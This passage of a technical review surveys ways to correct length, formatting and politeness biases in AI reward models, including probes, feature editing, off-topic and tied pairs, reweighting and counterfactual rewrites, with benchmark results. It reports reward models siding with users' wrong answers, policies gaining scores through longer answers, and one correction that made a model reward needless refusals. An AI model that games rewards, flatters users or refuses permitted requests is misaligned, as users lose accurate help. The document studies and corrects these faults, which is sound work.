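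*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested this correction on FsfairX, a public reward model. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.0% on pairs where the better answer was shorter, and fell from 95.1% to 93.5% on pairs where it was longer. Overall accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.1%.

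Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, instead look for length inside the reward model. They used school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, because a correct answer to one of these can be short or long. For each problem they had a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a verbose correct one (477 words). The correct solution should score above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is concise or verbose.

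None of the five reward models they tested met this standard. An older one, based on the DeBERTa language model, favoured verbose solutions. Several newer and generally more accurate ones sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a verbose correct one. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

To correct either fault, Fein and colleagues record the activations in the reward model's final layer, a long list of numbers $h$ that the model turns into a score. They average $h$ over the verbose correct solutions, subtract the average over the concise ones, and rescale the difference to length 1. The result is a direction $p$, called a linear probe, along which verbose and concise solutions differ. For any new answer they remove the part of $h$ that lies along this direction:

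$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

If the score is a weighted sum $w^{\top}h$, as it is in most reward models, the corrected score is

$$w^{\top}h' = w^{\top}h - (w^{\top}p)(p^{\top}h).$$

Here $p^{\top}h$ is the model's estimate of how verbose the answer is, and $w^{\top}p$ is the number of points the model gives for each unit of verbosity. The correction removes the points added for verbosity when $w^{\top}p$ is positive and restores the points deducted for it when $w^{\top}p$ is negative. Nobody has to know in advance whether a model rewards or penalises verbosity.

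The correction narrowed the gap between verbose and concise solutions. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues treat this as no meaningful loss, though their statistical test allowed for a drop of up to five points. They also ran best-of-N with 64 answers per prompt. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. Huang and colleagues' curve reduced it less, which Fein and colleagues attribute to the curve being fitted to answers from all prompts together. On maths problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers changed little, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

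The AlpacaEval test needed a new probe built from AlpacaEval prompts, rather than the one built from maths problems, so the direction for verbosity may depend on the kind of text. Lamparth and colleagues later re-tested published length corrections under optimisation and found failures that the usual tests did not reveal.

### Correcting the evaluation

AI judges have the same weakness as reward models, so a policy that learns to write longer answers can also climb a leaderboard. AlpacaEval has a language model compare each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline system and reports how often the system wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, added a statistical correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, a logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the system, and the difference in length between the two answers.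 In simplified form,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{1 - P(\text{win})} = m + c_x + b\,d,$$

where $m$ stands for the system's overall strength, $c_x$ for the effect of prompt $x$, and $d$ for how much longer the system's answer is than the baseline's. The *length-controlled win rate* is the average win probability that the regression gives when $d$ is set to zero.

Take a made-up system tested on 200 prompts, and ignore the differences between prompts. Its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's on 180 of them and wins 132 times, which is odds of 132 to 48, or 2.75. On the other 20 its answer is one standard deviation shorter and wins 9 times, odds of 9 to 11, or 0.82. The raw win rate is 141 out of 200, or 70.5%. The regression has to satisfy

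$$m + b = \log 2.75 = 1.01, \qquad m - b = \log 0.82 = -0.20,$$

which gives $m = 0.41$ and $b = 0.61$. With $d = 0$ only $m$ is left. It corresponds to odds of 1.5, or a length-controlled win rate of 60%. About half of the system's lead over the baseline came from writing longer answers.

The correction raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of anonymous systems, from 0.93 to 0.98. It doesn't adjust for anything else that may sway a judge, such as headings or bold text.

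### Editing features inside the reward model

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove the effect of formatting on a reward model's scores. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. A single feature often has a recognisable meaning. For example, one responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text. Sun and colleagues had a language model write 500 answers with Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold text), each with a plain copy in the same words. They then picked the ten features that were most strongly and consistently higher in the formatted copies. When the reward model scores a new answer, the method sets these ten features to zero, rebuilds the activations from what remains, and passes them through the rest of the model.

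They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers written in different styles. In the hardest condition, where the incorrect answer had the fancier style, the edit raised accuracy by 7.3 points on average. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points where the correct answer had the fancier style and by 1.0 where the styles matched. Some of this loss is desirable, because the models had been getting credit for choosing the better-formatted answer when it was also correct. But much of the bias remained, and the edited models were right in 44% to 61% of cases in the hardest condition.

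The ten features also transfer imperfectly to another reward model. Sun and colleagues found them in Skywork and switched them off in Tulu. Accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% in the hardest condition but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% in the easiest. Those features may have helped Tulu score answers for clarity and organisation. The method also worked on politeness in a small test with 200 questions. Adding phrases like "glad to help" to wrong answers lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and switching off politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

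Sun and colleagues also tried skipping the autoencoder and subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations from every answer, in each layer they edited. Average accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. This is consistent with the results of Fein and colleagues, whose probe also comes from an average difference, because the probe acts only on the final layer and removes from each answer only as much of the direction as that answer contains.

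Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons, and they include length among their targets. On 500 examples they measured how strongly each neuron's activation correlated with five attributes of an answer: its length, its number of paragraphs, its overlap with the prompt, its exclamation marks and its bold text. When the reward model scores a new answer, they replace the activations of the most strongly correlated neurons, $m$, with their median values $m^*$. The comparison between two answers becomes

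$$r(x_1, m^*) - r(x_2, m^*),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for the prompt with each answer. In causal analysis this is a *controlled direct effect*, the difference that remains when one pathway is held fixed. It isolates content only to the extent that these neurons carry the style and nothing else.

They compared this with a length penalty of 0.001 points per character and with Huang and colleagues' curve. They also used each version of the reward model to label answers to 60,000 prompts, then trained a Llama policy on the resulting pairs. These are the results for FsfairX. The first three columns of figures give its accuracy on RM-Bench, and the last two give the policy's win rates on AlpacaEval.

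| Correction | Correct answer more styled | Same style | Wrong answer more styled | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 46.9% | 44.0% |
| Fitted curve | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 47.1% | 43.1% |
| Edited neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 39.5% |

Shinoda and colleagues stress that editing neurons avoids the trade-offs of the other methods. For FsfairX this is true largely because the editing did so little. It changed fewer than one neuron in a thousand, and on RewardBench the model was still 17 points more accurate when the better answer was the longer one than when it was the shorter one. The evidence is better for GRM, a smaller reward model in which they edited 1.7% of the neurons. With the edited GRM, the policy's length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5%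 to 41.9% and its raw win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%, while its answers stayed about as long as before.

Other biases are harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The five models then sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Whenever removing a direction for agreement with the user made the models less likely to endorse wrong suggestions, it also made them worse in some other way, such as endorsing fewer correct ones. A good answer agrees with a user who is right, but the models seem to represent this agreement in much the same way as agreement with a user who is wrong.

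### When length carries information

The main objection to all these corrections is that length is often evidence of quality. A worked example makes an explanation longer, but also better for many readers. If long answers score higher for that reason, removing the correlation with length makes the reward worse.

The example from the first section, in which information makes answers both longer and better, shows how much a correction can cost. Quality $Q$ and length $L$ have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose the reward model is perfect, so that its score is exactly $Q$. A line fitted to score against length still has a slope of 0.8, and the correction subtracts it:

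$$r_{\text{corrected}} = Q - 0.8\,L.$$

Adding enough information to lengthen an answer by 2 standard deviations raises its quality by 2.0 but its corrected score by only 0.4. Padding an answer by the same amount lowers its corrected score by 1.6 and leaves its quality unchanged. Across the whole collection, the correction lowers the correlation between score and quality from 1 to 0.6.

Suppose instead that the reward model has a real bias, so that its score is $Q + 0.5L$. The fitted slope is then 1.3, and subtracting $1.3L$ gives $Q - 0.8L$ again. The correction removes the bias completely, whatever its size, but it always removes the legitimate 0.8 as well. The right slope to subtract was 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The fitted line can't be used to tell the two cases apart, because it only describes how score and length vary together.

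Training a quality head to have zero correlation with length has the same problem, and so does the regression in AlpacaEval. If the made-up system's 180 longer answers won partly because they explained more, some of the 10.5 points that the correction took away were deserved. Fein and colleagues' probe is better protected because it comes from pairs of correct solutions to the same problem, though a verbose solution may still include steps that help a student. The cleanest way to find the right amount of correction would be to rewrite answers so that they differ only in length, then compare them.

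Overcorrection happens in practice. In the table above, the fitted curve nearly reversed FsfairX's bias. FsfairX's error rate on pairs where the correct answer had the richer style rose from 12% to 40%, and its average accuracy over the three conditions did not improve. For GRM, the same correction raised that error rate from 13% to 30%. The length penalty was also too strong for GRM. When GRM labelled the policy's training data, the longer answer won 55% of the pairs without the penalty and 26% with it. The Llama policy trained on the labels made with the penalty wrote shorter answers than it had before any training. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%, but its raw win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2% and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.45 to 7.29 out of 10. Judged only by length-controlled win rate, the penalty would have looked like the best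 of the corrections tested on GRM.

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) addresses overcorrection. According to Fein and colleagues, it observes that existing ways of separating length from quality often go too far and lead to poor downstream results. Sun and colleagues summarise its remedy as weighting length according to context. This fits Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's point that the value of conciseness depends on the task. In the formula for the length penalty, the constant $\alpha$ would become a function of the prompt, high for a question that needs one sentence and perhaps negative for a request for a detailed guide.

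An adaptive weight avoids the crudest errors of a constant one. But a reward model that learns this weight from ordinary preference labels will also learn any preference raters have for length itself.

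## Pairing answers with prompts they do not belong to

Correcting for length requires someone to identify length as a problem first, but a reward model may also rely on stock phrases, emojis or habits of style that nobody has noticed. In *RRM* ("robust reward model"), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce the influence of all such features at once, without listing them. They moved answers to other prompts, which removes their relevance but keeps their style, and labelled the new pairs by rule.

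### Why ordinary pairs can hide the cause of a label

Their causal graph splits the influences on a label $C$ into two:

$$\text{prompt and answers} \longrightarrow S \longrightarrow C \;\overset{?}{\longleftarrow}\; A \longleftarrow \text{answers alone}$$

$S$ is how much better one answer serves the prompt than the other. $A$, the artefact, is any difference between the answers that a reader could see without knowing the prompt. The question mark means it is unknown whether artefacts affect the label at all.

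Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary preference data may not reveal whether artefacts affect the label. Suppose the log-odds of a label are a weighted sum of $S$ and $A$, and that $A$ always equals $S$ in the data. Then $2S$, $S + A$ and $2A$ give the same probability for every pair, even though the label depends only on $S$ under the first and only on artefacts under the last. Collecting more pairs of the same kind can't help, because $A$ equals $S$ in those too. The proof uses a perfect correlation, which real data rarely contain, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiments showed that a correlation of 0.6 is already harmful.

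### Three labelling rules

To separate $S$ from $A$, Liu and colleagues combine each prompt with answers to other prompts and label every possible pair as follows:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, keep the original winner.
- If only one belongs to it, that one wins.
- If neither belongs to it, the pair is a tie.

The second rule assumes that even a losing answer serves its own prompt better than an answer to a different question would.

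Take two prompts, one asking how to boil an egg and one asking why the sky is blue. Each has a winning answer with bold text and a losing answer in plain text. These are the six pairs for the egg question:

| Pair | Label | Does bold text win? |
|---|---|---|
| Bold egg answer, plain egg answer | Bold egg answer | Yes |
| Bold egg answer, bold sky answer | Bold egg answer | No difference in style |
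| Bold egg answer, plain sky answer | Bold egg answer | Yes |
| Plain egg answer, bold sky answer | Plain egg answer | No |
| Plain egg answer, plain sky answer | Plain egg answer | No difference in style |
| Bold sky answer, plain sky answer | Tie | Half a win |

The sky question gives the mirror image. Bold text won every time in the original data, but now it wins 2.5 of the 4 pairs in which the styles differ, or 62.5%. Liu and colleagues borrow answers from two other prompts, producing one original pair, eight pairs with one off-topic answer, and six ties. With that mixture, bold text would win 5 of 9, or 56%.

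### The experiment

Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs from public datasets and used them to train Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google chat model with 9 billion parameters, as an ordinary reward model. The model takes a prompt and two answers and outputs the probability that the first answer is better, so the target for a tie is 0.5. The rules produce 14 new pairs for each original pair. The researchers ran the ordinary model on a random half of the new pairs and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2. They then trained the robust model on the kept pairs and the originals, 2.4 million in total. These figures imply that the ordinary model was off by at least 0.2 on about a third of the new pairs it was run on.

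Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. The gain came from difficult chat questions (51.54% to 65.57%) and safety (78.54% to 83.90%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. The robust model trained on more than three times as many pairs, so longer training may account for some of the difference.

They then used the reward models to choose answers and to train policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy directly on preference pairs. Each pair consisted of the answers that the reward model scored best and worst out of five. They also trained ODIN, the model with separate heads for quality and length, on the same 700,000 pairs. The win rates come from AlpacaEval.

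| Reward model | Use | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 40.52% | 57.62% | 2,992 |
| Robust | Best of 64 | 62.82% | 63.03% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| Robust, without ties | DPO | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |
| Robust | DPO | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |

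With DPO, the robust model raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points but the raw win rate by only 2. Much of the gain therefore came from winning about as often with shorter answers. The robust model beat ODIN on both win rates, though ODIN's policy scored slightly higher on MT-Bench (8.39 against 8.31). Leaving out the ties lowered the length-controlled win rate by only 0.8 points and raised the MT-Bench score to 8.44.

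Liu and colleagues also planted an artefact of their own by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of a tenth of the winning answers in the training data, then trained both reward models again. They drew 8 or 64 answers per prompt, added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of them at random, and selected the answer each model scored highest. If the phrase had no effect on a model's scores, the selected answers would contain it about as often as the full set did. The phrase affected the robust model's selections less than the ordinary model's, and a similar test with an emoji had the same result.

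### Whether the artefact's influence is gone

Liu and colleagues state as a proposition that after training on the enlarged data there is no causal arrow from artefact to label, which is a stronger claim than that the artefact's effect is reduced. They argue that such an arrow would contradict the independence built into the added pairs. But the original pairs are still in the training set, and artefact and label are still correlated in them.

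The egg and sky answers provide a counterexample. Suppose a reward model gives every off-topic answer 0 points, every on-topic plain answer 10, and every on-topic bold answer 11. These scores agree with all twelve labels, including the ties. A policy that stays on topic can only score 10 or 11, so it learns to use bold text. The added pairs break the link between bold text and relevance, but the link that matters during policy training is between bold text and quality among relevant answers.

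A real network may not learn such a rule, since it has to ignore bold text in off-topic answers and ignoring it everywhere may be simpler. The planted phrase suggests that something like this happens, at least in part, because the phrase still appeared only in winning answers within the original pairs.

The best-of-64 results suggest that the robust model learned more than to recognise the topic, which might have been all the added pairs taught it, since they make up about 70% of the training data. All 64 candidates were answers to the same prompt, so topic could hardly have separated them, yet the robust model chose answers that won more often despite being much shorter.

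Treating everything that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artefact causes a different problem. Insults, dangerous instructions and false statements are bad under any prompt, but the third rule labels a safe and an unsafe answer as a tie when both are off-topic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem for safety, and suggest filtering the added pairs with a safety model or with AI feedback based on written rules. The same problem may explain the loss on reasoning, because some errors in a proof are visible without the question. They suggest this explanation for a smaller, 2-billion-parameter model, whose reasoning accuracy fell from 72.30% to 70.08%.

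### Ties between relevant answers

A tie between two *relevant* answers, one bold and one plain, would rule out the scoring with 10 and 11 points. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, developed a theory of why such ties help. They study DPO, which treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the policy's score for an answer and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to it. In their model, a policy is a set of weights $\theta$ on features of the answer, measured as changes from the reference policy. As long as the gaps between scores stay small, the best weights satisfy

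$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu,$$

where $\mu$ lists the winners' average lead over the losers in each feature, and $\Sigma$ contains the average products of those leads. With one constituent, quality $q$, and one correlate, length $\ell$, the weight on length is

$$\theta_\ell = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{qq}\,\mu_\ell - \Sigma_{q\ell}\,\mu_q}{\Sigma_{qq}\Sigma_{\ell\ell} - \Sigma_{q\ell}^2}.$$

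Let $\Sigma_{qq} = \Sigma_{\ell\ell} = 1$ and $\Sigma_{q\ell} = 0.8$, and suppose that winners lead by 0.5 in both quality and length. Leaving out the factor $2/\beta$, the policy's weights on quality and length are both $(0.5 - 0.4)/0.36 = 0.28$. The formula doesn't depend on the number of pairs, so more data from the same source only makes the estimate of the same wrong weight on length more precise.

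Moya and colleagues prove that a correlate gets some weight whenever winners lead in it or it is correlated with a constituent, unless the two terms in the numerator cancel. In the case of length, they cancel and the weight is zero when winners lead by 0.4, which is the lead to expect if labels depend only on quality and length rises in proportion to quality. Correlation alone is therefore not enough in this model, because length must also help predict the winner beyond what the quality feature already predicts. It probably often does in practice, since raters often like longer answers and reward models measure quality imperfectly.

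*Tie training* adds pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in their correlates, and picks the "winner" of each pair by coin flip. These random labels are useful because of the shape of the loss. If the model scores the two answers 2 points apart, the loss is 0.13 when the higher-scored answer wins the flip and 2.13 when it doesn't, an average of 1.13. If the model scores them equally, the loss is 0.69 either way. Training therefore pushes the gap towards zero. Since the answers differ only in correlates, the weights on constituents don't affect the gap, and training can close it only by changing the weights on correlates.

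In the simplest case, the theory bounds how far the weights on correlates shrink:

$$\frac{\text{weight with ties}}{\text{weight without ties}} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs, $\lambda_0$ is the average squared difference in a correlate among ordinary pairs, and $\sigma^2$ is the same average among ties. If a quarter of the data are ties, the bound is 0.75 when $\sigma^2 = \lambda_0$ and 0.375 when $\sigma^2 = 5\lambda_0$.

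To test this on a language model, Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as lobby size and the number of employees correlated with quality in training. The model trained with ordinary DPO chose correctly in 92.25% of new cases with the same correlation, but in only 64.20% when the correlation was reversed. The model trained with added ties chose correctly in 92.40% and 86.70%, respectively.

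*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about this research, reports a control in which the ties differed little in the irrelevant details. Accuracy under the reversed correlation rose only to 77%, so extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. In another experiment, with a small neural network, accuracy under reversal stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 ordinary pairs, but reached about 70% once ties made up a quarter of a large enough set.

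Designers could instead collect pairs in which the better answer is, for example, the shorter one. According to the post, such pairs reduce a correlate's weight faster, but they only work for known correlates, and too many of them make the model penalize the feature. Ties also work on unidentified correlates, provided that some of the tied answers differ in them. Ties stop changing the weight once it reaches zero, which avoids the overcorrection that some length penalties caused.

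Somebody still has to judge that two answers are equally good. A commenter on the post raised the case of a judge who can tell only which answers look good on careful inspection. The reply concedes that ties from such a judge can't take the model beyond that standard, though they can reduce its reliance on what looks good at a glance. Off-topic ties are attractive because they need no judge, but they are unlike the answers a policy normally gives.

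Training on tied pairs can also make performance worse. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that this happened in machine translation and summarisation when they added ties to ordinary DPO, but not when they used versions of DPO that assign a probability to ties.

### Choosing which ties to use

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (October 2026) asked which ties are worth training on. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally. For other ties, the exact effect also depends on how strongly the rest of the training data counteracts the change, which takes a lot of computation to determine for a large model. Some ties increase the model's reliance on correlates.

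They also derive a rule that needs less computation: train an ordinary model first, then pick the ties with the largest gap $m$ between its two scores, whichever answer it prefers. If the differences between tied answers follow a certain bell-shaped distribution, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$. A tie with a gap of 2 points then has about twelve times the expected benefit of one with a gap of half a point.

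On the hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In a second task, the safe answer was always the better one. It usually had more emojis in training but fewer in the test. Chosen ties gave 68.4% accuracy on this task, compared with 59.3% for random ones. The advantage shrank as the number of chosen ties approached the size of the pool.

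Moya and colleagues made their ties by swapping the irrelevant details of a hotel or deleting emojis, so they could be confident the answers were about equally good. When ties come from human judges, a large gap could also mean that the judge was wrong and the model right, and the rule would then favour mislabelled pairs. *Selective Tie Learning* leaves open how to construct reliable ties for natural data.

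### Reweighting the pairs that already exist

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, add no pairs at all. They change how much each existing pair counts, using RM-Bench, the test with correct and incorrect answers in different styles, to define what should change. The method, called *patterning*, has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary reward model.
2. Sample many slightly altered versions of it that still fit the training data well.
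3. For each training pair, measure how its loss varies across these versions together with the loss on each part of RM-Bench. If versions that do better on the pair also do better on a part of the test, giving the pair more weight should improve that part.
4. Choose a target, such as a lower loss where the wrong answer has the fancier style and a higher loss where the correct one does. Then solve for the smallest change in the weights that should produce it.
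5. Retrain with the new weights. If a pair's weight is negative, swap its winner and loser.

The target requires a higher loss in the easy condition because part of the model's accuracy there came from style. Wang and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 9B and about 74,500 preference pairs, 5.3% of which ended up with swapped labels.

| RM-Bench questions | Reward model | Correct answer more styled | Same style | Wrong answer more styled |
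|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| All | Reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| Chat | Ordinary | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| Chat | Reweighted | 65.5% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Safety questions that deserve an answer | Ordinary | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% |
| Safety questions that deserve an answer | Reweighted | 52.2% | 75.4% | 89.1% |

On chat questions, the reweighted model did equally well whichever answer had the fancier style, and it lost nothing where the styles matched. On safety questions that deserve an answer, it did much worse in two of the three conditions.

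Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause of this failure. They found 2,112 training pairs in which the loser was a short refusal and the winner was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and more than a quarter of them had swapped labels. By pushing against length, the method had also trained the model to give higher scores to needless refusals. When they set these weights back to 1 and retrained, the drop in the easy condition shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the overall gain in the hard condition remained.

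A more detailed target, with separate goals for each kind of question, nearly avoided that drop and still raised accuracy in the hard condition by 10.2 points. But it required swapping 18.1% of the labels, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target. RewardBench 2 is the more independent check, because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the targets and to measure the results, although they had also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

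Measuring the effect of every pair took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. The weights can be reused to some extent with other models. With the simpler target, weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model raised accuracy in the hard condition by 16.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 13.6 points for a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

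## Rewriting answers one quality at a time

A reward model mainly learns about relevance from mismatched prompts. A more direct way to teach it what makes one relevant answer better than another is to change one quality of an answer and label the better version. Two versions that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single quality form a *counterfactual pair*. Adding such pairs to the training data is called counterfactual data augmentation.

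Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a language model to edit answers. Their method, CROME (from "causally robust reward modeling"), deliberately changes only the qualities that make an answer good, so nobody has to list in advance the features that merely correlate with them.

### One answer from start to finish

CROME starts from ordinary preference pairs, in this case about 60,000 from UltraFeedback. One prompt asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. Both answers give a table with greenhouse gases and land use. The winner also explains that the gases trap heat, gives deforestation as an example, and adds that warming has many causes. The loser omits all this and refers the reader to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist. The pair then goes through six steps:

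1. **List the attributes.** A language model called the oracle, here Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the prompt and both answers and names five qualities that matter, with weights: accuracy (0.30), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.20), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.10). The weights play no part in the training loss. For each quality, the oracle also lists five things that raise or lower it.
2. **Rewrite.** The oracle improves the loser and degrades the winner, once for each quality, under instructions to leave everything else alone. The accuracy upgrade explains the greenhouse effect and why dark surfaces absorb more heat. The accuracy downgrade claims that the gases "make the sky brighter".
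3. **Verify.** A language model checks that the intended quality changed noticeably and that the others did not. Nine of the ten rewrites pass. The conciseness upgrade fails, perhaps because it also lost the table's header row.
4. **Label.** An upgraded answer beats the original loser, and the original winner beats a degraded answer.
5. **Add ties.** The accuracy upgrade also lengthened the answer from 64 words to 96, so the pair could teach the model to reward length. To counter this, CROME attaches pairs to unrelated prompts, such as a question about serial cables, and labels them as ties.
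6. **Filter.** As with the mismatched prompts, only pairs on which an ordinary reward model is off by more than 0.2 stay in. If that model gives the upgraded answer a 90% chance of winning, the pair goes. At 70%, the pair stays.

The new pairs expand the dataset to about 21 times its original size, and filtering reduces it to about 3.5 times. With $\Delta$ for the gap between two answers' scores, training minimises

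$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{pairs with a winner}} \log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big], \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

The first sum is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second is smallest when tied answers get equal scores.

The filter may reduce reliance on length as much as the ties do. An ordinary model that favors long answers already ranks most of the longer upgrades correctly, so the filter tends to remove those pairs. In the remaining pairs, the better version should less often be the longer one.

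### Accuracy on test pairs

Srivastava and colleagues compared CROME with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, the robust reward model trained on mismatched prompts. All three started from Gemma-2-9B-it and were trained on UltraFeedback. Each model takes both answers as input and predicts which is better. The figures are accuracies on RewardBench, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward model | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
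|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| CROME | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Almost all of CROME's lead over RRM came from safety and reasoning, the two areas where RRM's off-topic ties can mislead. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) claimed gains of up to 5.4 points on average and 13.2 in safety in the first version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, close to the current 5.3 and 12.4. For reward models that score each answer separately, CROME led RRM by only 2.0 points on average and was 3.3 points worse on difficult chat questions.

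On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, CROME scored 74.0%, slightly below the ordinary model (74.6%) and RRM (75.2%), so a routine validation test would have ranked it last. Its advantage was smaller with better training data. When all three methods used 20,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, CROME led RRM by 1.2 to 3.3 points, depending on the category. On RewardBench 2, it led by 1.6 points overall but did worse than both other models at maths and at following precise instructions.

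Another test, reWordBench, alters RewardBench examples in ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them or adding a web address. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from its description because its creators had not released the data. CROME beat RRM by 9.1 points on average and did better under 21 of the 23 kinds of change. Four of these kinds put a "jailbreak", text meant to bypass a model's safety training, before safety prompts, and they account for 5.7 of the 9.1 points. CROME led by 5.6 points on paraphrased examples. It scored 31 points lower than RRM when the losing code sample was appended to the winning one in a position where it would never run.

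CROME also chose the correct answer in 83.2% of 761 selected RewardBench pairs in which that answer was at least 100 tokens shorter, compared with 67.7% for RRM and 63.5% for the ordinary model. Part of this lead may again come from performance on safety prompts, since the correct response to a harmful request is often a short refusal.

### Choosing answers and training policies

In best-of-N tests on RewardBench prompts, GPT-4 compared the answers selected by CROME and RRM. GPT-4 was told to focus on content rather than length or style. With N = 4, it preferred CROME's answer in 28% of comparisons and RRM's in 14%, and the rest were ties. With N = 32, it preferred CROME's in 45% and RRM's in 22%. Ties were less common with the larger N, but CROME won about twice as often as RRM in both cases.

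On WildGuardTest, a safety test that includes harmful requests, a larger N made the selected answers less safe under all three reward models. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 32.2% at N = 2 to 39.4% at N = 32 with CROME, and from 32.5% to 41.7% with RRM. The gap between the methods did widen as N grew, as Srivastava and colleagues emphasise.

They also trained policies with direct preference optimisation. CROME's policy had a length-controlled win rate of 59.9% on AlpacaEval, against 56.2% for RRM's and 52.4% for the ordinary reward model's. Its raw win rate was 78.5%, slightly below RRM's 79.6%. Its answers averaged 3,445 characters, against 3,572 with the ordinary reward model, so CROME's good results on pairs with short correct answers did not lead to a concise policy.

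### Which pairs help

Srivastava and colleagues trained versions of CROME with different kinds of ties. The table gives the difference from RRM in percentage points.

| Training pairs added | RewardBench average | Difficult chat | reWordBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites only | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Rewrites and unrelated-prompt ties | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| Rewrites and paraphrase ties | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
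| Rewrites and matched-content ties | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Rewrites and both unrelated-prompt and matched-content ties | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

To make matched-content ties, the oracle rewrites the losing answer so that its content is as good as the winner's while its style stays the same. Both answers in these ties are relevant, unlike those in the unrelated-prompt ties.

The rewrites alone account for most of the improvement, including nearly all of it in safety and reasoning. Adding ties on unrelated prompts recovered the accuracy lost on difficult chat questions but slightly lowered accuracy on reworded inputs. Matched-content ties helped most with reworded inputs. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that every kind of neutral pair beats rewrites alone, but their figures only partly support this. They chose unrelated-prompt ties for the main method because these need no further editing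 and gave the best RewardBench average.

The volume of data doesn't explain the results. Giving RRM 50% more training data left its accuracy unchanged at about 82.5%.

### Pairs that separate length from content

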